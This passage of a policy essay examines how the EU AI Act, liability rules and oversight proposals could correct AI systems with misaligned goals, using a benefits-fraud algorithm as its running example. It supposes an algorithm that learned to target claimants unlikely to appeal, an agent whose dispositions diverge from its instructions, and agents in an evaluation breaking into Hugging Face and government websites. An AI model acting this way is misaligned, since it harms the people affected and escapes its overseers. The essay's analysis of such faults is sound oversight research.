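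But a system with a bad goal may still conform to the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the Act judges performance by accuracy, robustness and consistency, and doesn't directly require a system to behave as people expect. The technical standards meant to define these terms don't specify how accurate a system must be. A provider whose algorithm was right 99.5 percent of the time might argue that it conformed, even if its errors all came from the same objective and affected the same kind of family.

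**An authority orders a repair.** Article 79 requires an authority to evaluate a system if it has sufficient reason to think the system poses a risk (European Commission, *Article 79*). If the authority finds that the system breaks the Act's rules, it must order the company concerned to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. A provider might not be able to retrain and test a system that quickly, so it may have to withdraw it in the meantime. Authorities can also demand measures when a high-risk system complies with the Act but still presents a risk (European Commission, *Article 82*), so they could act on the algorithm that is right 99.5 percent of the time.

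An authority has to learn about a problem before it can act. The European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* page describes complaints from individuals as essential to enforcement. But the benefits algorithm has learned to choose people who don't complain, so an authority relying on complaints could hear least about this kind of fault. If they have the staff, authorities can also inspect a provider's data and source code, which doesn't depend on victims complaining. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, Germany's draft law envisaged 100 full-time posts for its national body, which would have many other tasks.

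The start dates of these rules leave another gap. The authorities' procedure took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79* page. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include the duties in Articles 14, 20 and 26. Until December 2027, an authority can therefore evaluate the benefits algorithm, but few of the high-risk requirements to evaluate it against will be in force.

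### When liability pays for a repair

Under the responsibility reading, a provider might also fix a misaligned goal without anyone passing on an overseer's observations. If the provider has to pay for the harm, it has a financial reason to find and fix the goal itself.

Suppose a system makes 1,000,000 decisions, of which 5,000 are harmful because its objective is wrong. Overseers catch 40 percent of the harmful decisions in time. Each of the other 3,000 costs its victim €1,000, for a total of €3 million. Changing the objective would cost the provider €2 million.

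If the repair costs €2 million and the remaining harm is €3 million, a provider acting on liability alone makes the repair only if it has to pay for more than two thirds of that harm. If it has to pay for half, it pays €1.5 million in compensation and saves €500,000 by leaving the objective alone.

If better training and clearer screens raise the share that overseers catch to 70 percent, the remaining harm falls to €1.5 million. The repair would then cost the provider more than it saves, even if the provider bears all of that harm.

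| Harmful decisions caught | Remaining harm | Share the provider must bear before repair pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | €5 million | more than 40% |
| 40% | €3 million | more than 67% |
| 60% | €2 million | no share is enough (at 100%, it breaks even) |
| 70% | €1.5 million | no share is enough |

Better oversight reduces the harm, but it also reduces the provider's financial reason to fix the goal. It also produces more evidence of the fault, since overseers reject 3,500 harmful decisions rather than 2,000. Better oversight therefore makes a repair more likely if that evidence reaches the provider and the law requires it to act, but less likely if the provider responds only to liability.

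But the evidence would be hard to interpret. In the earlier signal detection example, an officer who caught 40 percent of wrong flags also overrode 4 percent of correct ones. Overseers with the same rates would reject about 40,000 good decisions along with the 2,000 harmful ones, so only about one rejection in 20 would be evidence of the faulty objective.

The example depends on several assumptions:

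- The provider knows about the fault, what it costs and how to fix it.
- Every victim who suffers harm claims compensation and receives exactly €1,000.
- The repair removes the fault completely and creates no new ones.
- The provider faces no fines, lost customers or damage to its reputation.
- Oversight is free, and catching a harmful decision prevents all of its harm.
- The million decisions are all that the system will ever make.

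Relaxing these assumptions can change the result in either direction. If only half of the 3,000 victims claim, a fully liable provider pays €1.5 million and doesn't correct the objective. Such a low claim rate is a realistic worry when the system has learned to choose people who don't appeal. But at the 70 percent catch rate, a 5 percent chance of a €15 million fine would add €750,000 to the expected cost of doing nothing, so a fully liable provider would make the repair if that removed the risk of a fine.

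At the 70 percent catch rate, on the stated assumptions and counting only money, the provider is right to leave the objective alone, because the repair would cost more than the harm it prevented. But oversight also costs money. If each review costs 50 cents and a repair would make the reviews unnecessary, reviews and remaining harm together cost €2 million, as much as the repair. At any higher price per review, the repair is cheaper overall, but the deployer pays the overseers, so the provider has no reason to count their wages. If the system made a second million decisions, the remaining harm would double to €3 million, and the two-thirds threshold would apply again.

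A legislature may also reject the comparison. At the 70 percent catch rate, 1,500 people still suffer a loss they shouldn't have. Article 20 requires a provider to repair or withdraw a non-conforming system even if compensating its victims would cost less. This difference between a duty to correct and a duty to pay matters for misaligned goals because the provider can often predict that the same harm will happen again.

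### Can deployers pass the cost back?

An obvious reply is that it shouldn't matter whom the law makes liable. If the agency has to pay the €3 million, it should be willing to pay the provider up to that much for a repair that costs €2 million. It could also negotiate a lower price, insist on a contract that makes the provider reimburse it, or buy from a competitor. This reply applies the economist Ronald Coase's argument that people who can bargain cheaply and with good information will reach an efficient arrangement whoever is initially liable.

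This argument may well be correct for a large buyer with good data. A national tax authority that spends hundreds of millions on software, for example, can probably get a faulty objective changed. But the argument fails in at least three situations.

The agency may not know that the system has a misaligned objective. If so, it can't bargain over that objective, and it may blame the wrongful flags on ordinary error or careless officers. The provider is more likely to know the real cause, but it has little reason to disclose it if it isn't liable.

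The deployer may have little bargaining power. If 50 agencies share the €3 million loss equally, each loses €60,000, and none would pay €2 million to fix everyone's algorithm. They could share the cost of the fix, but each would be tempted to let the others pay. The provider's standard contract may also disclaim responsibility. Gardhouse and colleagues point to experience in the United States, where software providers shifted risk management onto their users, and warn that this works badly when the people responsible have no practical control.

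Finally, the cost may fall on someone who can't pay it or pass it on. If the agency disciplines the benefits officer, she has no contract with the provider to renegotiate and couldn't fund a €2 million repair, so the provider's costs stay the same. Similarly, victims who never claim bear their own losses, and the agency pays nothing for them. Existing law usually makes the employer pay rather than the overseer, so an overseer rarely bears the whole cost. But where discipline convinces the public or a manager that someone has dealt with the problem, it can remove the pressure to look for the goal behind it.

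The provider is also not always the one who can change the goal. The agency may have asked for an algorithm that maximises money recovered, in which case the agency is the right organisation to hold liable. The AI Act partly allows for this. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on a provider's duties. The original provider must then generally cooperate, unless it clearly ruled out adapting its system for high-risk use.

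### AI agents

Suppose the agency replaces its algorithm with an AI agent that reads claims, writes to employers for payroll records and pauses payments without asking anyone. Requiring an official to approve each step would defeat the purpose of having an agent. Baum and colleagues argue that reviewing only overall patterns doesn't solve the problem, because some harms become visible only after many actions have taken effect.

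They use a self-driving car to show that individual actions can look right when the goal is wrong. The car might respond perfectly to every reason to brake, merge or yield, but still fail to follow the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. An overseer who checked each manoeuvre would find nothing to override. Similarly, every letter the benefits agent wrote could be polite, accurate and lawful, while its choice of whom to write to correlated with how likely people were to give up.

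Baum and colleagues propose that the person or organisation the agent acts for should set rules, values and limits before it starts, and specify when it must hand a decision to a human. Afterwards, they inspect the agent's logs and revise the instructions. The agency's managers might bar the agent from using a claimant's history of appeals and require it to consult an official before it pauses a family's only income. This is closer to system correction than overriding single letters is, because each revision affects everything the agent does next.

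It also matches responsibility to control better than a sign-off rule does, since whoever wrote the instructions can rewrite them. Baum and colleagues sort failures into specification, translation, compliance and inspection, and different people may be responsible for each. If managers told the agent to recover as much money as possible, they should answer for that instruction. If they told it to treat claimants fairly and it didn't comply, the fault may lie in how a developer trained it. In the second case, new instructions may not help. Baum and colleagues note that an agent may have acquired dispositions that diverge from its instructions, and that a conversation may not change them.

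An agent's provider may be unable to repair those dispositions if it built the agent on another company's general-purpose model. When the misaligned goal came from the model's training, the provider can restrict or withdraw the agent, but probably only the model's developer can retrain the model. Gardhouse and colleagues add that the Act doesn't require model developers to disclose enough for the provider to understand such faults.

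Liability also becomes weaker when several companies share it. Suppose the model's developer, the agent's provider and the agency each bear a third of the €3 million in the earlier example. Each loses €1 million, so none would pay for a €2 million repair alone, even though their combined losses exceed its cost. They could bargain, but they would first have to agree on which part of the system was at fault. Gardhouse and colleagues expect this to be difficult with agents, because harm can come from the interaction of a model, its tools and its setting.

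The overseer's emergency powers are less useful too. A stop button triggered by certain events works only if someone has anticipated those events. Reversing an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to, and a letter that has frightened a family into dropping its claim can't be unsent. Gardhouse and colleagues call it naive to assume, as Article 14 does, that overseers can follow an agent's behavior in real time and that halting or reversing it is feasible. Their criticism may hold for an agent that acts at great speed with no limits on its tools, but it less obviously applies to one that can only send letters after a two-hour delay.

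Some agents may fall outside the repair duties, since the main duties cover only high-risk systems. Draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026 would limit this gap. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, a general-purpose system would count as high-risk under these guidelines unless its provider consistently excluded high-risk uses in all relevant materials, and a disclaimer in the terms of service wouldn't be enough.

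Developers of the most advanced models can follow a voluntary code of practice that requires them to assess the risk of losing control of a model. If a developer finds a risk unacceptable, the code requires it to restrict the model or not deploy it, which makes the company that can change the model responsible for correcting the system. But Gardhouse and colleagues find that the code includes little about how to keep agents under control and doesn't discuss emergency stops for models.

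Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if its behavior drifts in ways nobody can trace. If they are right, the provider has to keep such an agent off the market until people can trace its behavior. Assigning an official to watch the agent and answer for it wouldn't solve the problem. We would expect this on the correction reading, but the conclusion is one group of specialists' interpretation, and no court has confirmed it.

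### The OpenAI incidents of 2026

Several incidents in 2026 involved OpenAI's AI agents. In July, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Other incidents involved US government websites and the Australian Medicare portal.

OpenAI, the organisation that could change the systems, responded publicly as a company and paused some of its training.

These incidents aren't a test of Article 14, which did not yet apply. The Hugging Face attack came from an evaluation, not from a high-risk system that a customer was using. The company running the agents had developed them, whereas in the benefits case the agency would have to persuade a separate company to act.

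Pausing training stops a company from making a system more capable while the cause of its behavior is unclear. But if the system has a misaligned goal, it will still have that goal when training resumes unless the developers have changed it.

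## Proposals to keep responsibility with those who have control

In the benefits case, unlike at OpenAI, the officer, her managers and the software company share control. Several legal scholars and the UK Parliament have looked for rules that make people answer for what they control. To improve on a sign-off rule, such a proposal should leave somebody answerable after harm occurs, ensure that this person or body had the power to prevent it, and give somebody a reason to repair the system.

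### Evidence before adoption

Green thinks governments should stop relying on human oversight as their main safeguard and adopt what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would have to write a report that justifies using an algorithm at all and gives evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. It couldn't use the algorithm until the public or an elected body approved the report.

Green would ban some uses, such as police facial recognition, which he considers unjust however accurate it becomes. For other uses, the agency would assess how much the decision depends on individual judgement and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm has passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness on the task in question, and outsiders can inspect its code, training data and development. The tests would be stricter when the stakes are higher.

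| | Little need for individual judgement | Great need for individual judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy algorithm | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| Trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm makes most or all of the decisions | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

An agency that wanted people and an algorithm to work together would first have to run experiments. Green suggests starting with laypeople, because they are quick to recruit, to find out where the collaboration fails, and then testing the best designs on the staff who will do the job. One design has people record a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring the collaboration, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities. None of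 the policies Green reviewed required testing people and the algorithm together before adoption.

As an example of public approval, he cites Cambridge, Massachusetts. Under a 2018 ordinance, city departments must publish a report on any surveillance technology they want to use, and the city council discusses it at an open meeting before accepting or rejecting it.

An agency head who had signed such a justification would find it hard to blame an officer later, and she would have had the power to reject the algorithm. Green would still hold overseers accountable, but less so where the agency shouldn't have been using the algorithm or couldn't reasonably expect anyone to catch its errors. His proposal is weaker on correcting algorithms, because he doesn't specify which monitoring results would require an agency to fix or withdraw one.

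It would also be slow and expensive. A small county can't easily run two rounds of experiments, and if the algorithm is better than the staff, people get worse decisions during the delay. Green limits the requirement to high-stakes uses, and agencies that buy the same software could share some of the research. The delay can also prevent serious harm. If Michigan's unemployment agency had had to test its fraud system on past cases before accusing anyone, it would probably have noticed that most of the accusations were wrong.

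Regulators will need similar evidence to enforce Article 14 of the AI Act. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* compares checklists with experiments. A checklist might cover whether the overseer has had training, has been told about automation bias, and has a stop button. The welfare agency could pass it even if its officers never caught a wrong flag. In an experiment, researchers would count how many faulty outputs the overseers noticed and correctly overrode while monitoring the system for a set time.

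Experiments require expertise in psychology, their results may not carry over to another workplace, and a company may have to repeat them when the system or the staff changes. The paper therefore suggests combining the methods, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. That seems too lenient, since a checklist can give a clear pass to oversight that doesn't work. It would be safer to require an experiment when the stakes are high or overseers almost never override the system.

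The paper doesn't discuss rare failures, which are a serious difficulty for experiments. In the earlier signal detection example, one flag in 100 was wrong, so officers would have to review 10,000 flags to see 100 wrong ones. Ten officers reviewing 120 flags a day could do this in under nine working days. But if a system fails once in a million decisions, the same test would almost certainly include no failures.

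Testers can avoid this problem by planting errors, as airports do when they project images of fictional weapons onto X-ray screens. If officers caught 40 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate would probably lie between about 30 and 50 percent, which is precise enough to distinguish them from officers who catch 77 percent. But if planted errors are much more common than real ones, officers may look harder than they normally would, and the test would then overestimate their catch rate. Testers can also plant only the errors they have thought of, so no planted flag would involve back pay if nobody knew that the algorithm misread it.

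### Rules for the whole system

If a test shows that oversight doesn't work, somebody must be responsible for making it work. Crootof and colleagues advise lawmakers to regulate the whole human-machine system (the technology, the person and the organisation around them) instead of just adding a person. They draw their models from American safety regulation.

Federal rules for systems that automatically stop trains require designers to allow for an operator's imperfect memory and limited capacity to take in information. Designers must make sure that the operator gets adequate warning before she has to act, and timely feedback on what the automation is doing and why. The rules also limit displays to seven colours. Companies must document their assumptions about human performance so that they can later check them against experience. The welfare agency presumably assumed that an officer could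 judge a flag in four minutes, but no rule required it to record or test that assumption.

The operators at Three Mile Island had no direct reading of the cooling water level. After the accident, the US nuclear regulator began requiring certain applicants to submit a control room design that reflected state-of-the-art knowledge of human factors. Its design guidelines run to 563 pages. The requirement addressed the kind of fault that had misled the operators, which blaming them could not have fixed.

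Good design isn't enough if the organisation or the law punishes people for using their judgement. Many American states require doctors to consult an algorithm before they prescribe controlled drugs such as opioids. The company behind it insists that its score doesn't replace a doctor's diagnosis, but a doctor who overrules a high score risks prosecution for overprescribing. Crootof and colleagues call this a double bind and expect it to discourage doctors from correcting the algorithm.

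Another suggestion is that a diagnostic system could respond differently to a doctor who notes one error, the head of a practice who has found a pattern of errors, and a hospital administrator who sets policy on when to use the system. In a benefits system, this would allow officers' individual rejections to be passed to someone who could ask for the algorithm to be changed.

This approach can create strong pressure to fix a flawed design, since a regulator that issues licences can refuse one until the design is good enough. Whether anyone is answerable for the whole system depends on how the law divides the duties. Crootof and colleagues criticise the 2021 draft of the AI Act for splitting them between providers and users, so that nobody was really responsible for the human and the machine together. They warned that the draft might overload the overseer or set her up for blame. The final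 Act partly addresses this criticism by requiring deployers to choose competent overseers and support them, but it still splits the duties.

Crootof and colleagues concede that such regulation is costly. Their examples come from industries where failures can kill people, and they accept that heavy rules won't always be appropriate elsewhere. It is also much easier to count train crashes than to measure whether an overseer has protected someone's dignity. They respond that a human in the loop may not be worth the effort, and that risk assessments, design goals and performance standards for the algorithm can sometimes achieve more. A legislature unwilling to pay for effective oversight could then regulate the algorithm directly instead of keeping an overseer who can't do the job.

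### Moving liability away from the overseer

In *Humans Outside the Loop*, Tschider (2024) proposes shifting liability from the people who supervise an AI system to the people and companies that design, train and test it. Her argument concerns American law, where a company can use contracts and the defence of human error to avoid paying for harm.

Tschider imagines a contract in which a factory agrees to cover any claims that arise because it didn't follow a robot maker's manual. If the manual tells a worker to supervise the robots and intervene, the robot maker can blame the worker for nearly any accident. She thinks courts should refuse to enforce clauses that transfer liability for AI to an individual, though they could still allow transfers to a sophisticated organisation. An individual usually lacks the information to accept such a risk knowingly, and a company that can pass on its liability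 has less reason to test its product.

Tschider would also regulate AI before any harm occurs. Developers would have to meet a safety standard that assumes no human is available to supervise the system. They could rely on an overseer only if they designed her role into the system and made sure she was prepared for it. Anyone still injured could sue over the design, and would have less to prove about how the company could have designed it better. Green would put a similar burden on agencies by presuming that human oversight doesn't work until they show that it does.

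This would make the developer answerable for choices it controls and give it a financial reason to repair a dangerous system. That reason may still be too weak if many victims never claim, as in the earlier incentive example. The developer also doesn't set the overseer's workload. Tschider would allow suits against companies that license AI, under different requirements from those for developers, and these suits could cover some of what happens in the workplace.

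More liability could discourage innovation. The legal scholar Ryan Abbott, whom Tschider discusses, worries that holding manufacturers responsible could stifle automation even where it would reduce accidents. Tschider tries to limit this effect by avoiding strict liability, keeping the rules general enough for different industries, and rejecting advance certification, which she thinks would be especially costly for start-ups and small businesses. If developers are protected from liability, victims and overseers bear the cost of accidents instead. The objection is strongest for products that mostly benefit people other than the buyer, because the developer would pay for the harm these products cause but couldn't charge for all their benefits.

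The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the overseer directly. It creates the role of "user-in-charge" for someone who is in a position to control a car while an authorised self-driving feature is driving it. This person generally can't be guilty of an offence that arises from how the feature drives. If the car runs a red light, regulators deal with the "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, which takes responsibility for how the car behaves. Regulators can fine the entity, order it to put things right, or suspend the car's authorisation. Under a 2018 Act, the car's insurer compensates victims and can then claim against whoever was liable.

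The immunity has exceptions. If the car asks her to take over and she doesn't do so within the time allowed, she becomes responsible for the driving again. She must also remain fit to drive, and she is still responsible for things that don't depend on how the car drives itself, such as insurance, children's seat belts and where she leaves it parked.

The Act treats a car as driving itself only if nobody has to monitor the car or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. The operator in Tempe and the Tesla driver in Florida were both supposed to watch the road, so this immunity would not have covered either of them. The UK Parliament thus avoided relying on people to watch a machine that rarely fails, which they are known to do badly. This was possible only because the Act requires the car to be safe without a person's attention, a condition that few systems that now have an overseer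 could meet.

In June 2025, the government said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, after making the detailed regulations. Until it does, there will be no prosecutions or accident figures from which to judge how well the immunity works.

Shielding overseers from blame might also make them careless. The cockpit experiments give this worry some support, since accountability reduced errors among students, though not reliably among pilots. The best response is to protect overseers only from blame for failures they couldn't have prevented. The exception for ignored requests to take over takes this approach, as does Green's idea of reducing accountability without removing it.

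It can be hard to tell what someone could have prevented. A user-in-charge who suddenly has to take over on a wet motorway might be in a similar position to the pilots of Air France 447. The Act tries to prevent this by requiring the car to give her enough time to respond, and to deal safely with the situation if she doesn't. Experiments are needed to determine whether, for example, ten seconds is enough.

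### Promising to pay if oversight fails

Providers could also accept responsibility voluntarily through the contractual promises mentioned earlier. The promised payment may have to exceed the client's actual loss, and a September 2026 preprint by Bauer models how large a payment courts would enforce. The model covers contractual penalties, not fines under the AI Act.

It rests on three main assumptions:

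- Courts enforce more than the actual loss only if this protects a legitimate interest, and they would accept the upkeep of human expertise as such an interest.
- They accept it only in cases where a promise of the size that the parties expect to be enforceable would be large enough to show that a provider's oversight is real.
- Cases differ in how easily a client can prove a failure, and therefore in how large the promise must be.

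Let *m* be the multiple of the actual loss that parties expect courts to enforce, and *F*(*m*) the share of cases in which a promise of that size is large enough. For England, Bauer assumes that courts enforce four times the loss in those cases and only the loss itself in the others. Courts then enforce an average multiple of 1 + 3*F*(*m*), which parties come to expect in the next round of contracts.

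In Bauer's model, English courts could end up enforcing large promises or none, depending on what parties expect at the start. If parties expect 2.5 times the loss, the promise is large enough in about 77 percent of cases. The average is then 3.3, so expectations rise and eventually settle at 4. If parties expect 1.5 times the loss, the promise is large enough in only about 1 percent of cases. The average falls to 1.03, and expectations settle at 1, where no promise is large enough. The tipping point between the two outcomes is a starting expectation of about 1.77 times the loss.

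In January 2026, some providers' liability insurance began excluding generative AI, which may limit what they can afford to promise. In Bauer's model, courts stop enforcing large promises if providers go long enough without being able to credibly pay 1.77 times the loss. Restoring the insurance would not by itself reverse this, though a clear appeal ruling might.

This is a formal model, not an empirical study, and other plausible inputs put the tipping point between about 1.6 and 2.2. Bauer discloses that he runs a compliance advisory firm. Software has verified that some of the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but this doesn't show that the assumptions are true. No court has yet tested the first assumption, and Bauer accepts that a single decision could refute it. Providers might also avoid the problem by writing the payment into the contract as a price adjustment, which English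 courts don't review as a penalty.

Even if Bauer is right, the money would go to the client, which in the benefits case is the agency, not the family. The promise would give the provider a reason to maintain good human oversight, but not necessarily to repair the algorithm.

### The benefits officer's case

Green's institutional oversight and Tschider's safety standard are the strongest of these proposals in the benefits officer's case. Together, they apply to the agency that sets her working conditions and the company that can change the algorithm. Immunity like that given to the user-in-charge would suit her only if the algorithm were safe enough to stop payments without her.

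Under Green's proposal, the agency would have to justify the algorithm before using it. Deciding whether to stop a family's income arguably takes considerable individual judgement, and an algorithm that confuses back wages with a second job is not trustworthy, so officials would decide without it. If the company fixed the error and published convincing tests, the agency could propose using the algorithm to assist officials, but would have to show that officials made better decisions with it.

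Suppose the agency tested two arrangements. Officers given four minutes and a risk score caught 40 of 100 planted errors, while officers given payroll records and more time caught 77. The agency would have to publish both results and defend its choice before an elected body. If it chose the cheaper arrangement and a family then lost its income, critics could ask the agency's head why she had accepted 37 more missed errors in every 100.

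Under Tschider's standard, the company would have to design the algorithm as though no officer would check its flags. It would therefore have to test how often the flags were wrong, and tests that included people with irregular pay would probably expose the problem with back wages. To count the officer as a safeguard, the company would have to prepare her for that role, for example by putting payroll records on her screen and telling the agency how many flags she could review in a day. It couldn't use a contract to make her personally liable for what it had failed to provide.

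Product liability law generally excludes purely financial losses. Unless Tschider's proposal also covered them, the family might still get nothing from the company, and their best claim would be against the agency.

A misaligned goal would be harder to catch under either proposal. If the algorithm had learned to flag people who rarely appeal, planted errors wouldn't reveal it unless the testers already suspected something like this. The agency could commit in its written justification to fully investigating a random sample of flags, whether or not anyone appealed, and to sending the company the results. Approval could lapse if wrongful flags in the sample exceeded a published limit, and the agency would then have to get the algorithm repaired or stop using it.

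The officer would still have some responsibility. If the payroll records were on her screen and she had time to read them, but she approved the flag without looking, her manager could fairly blame her for that.
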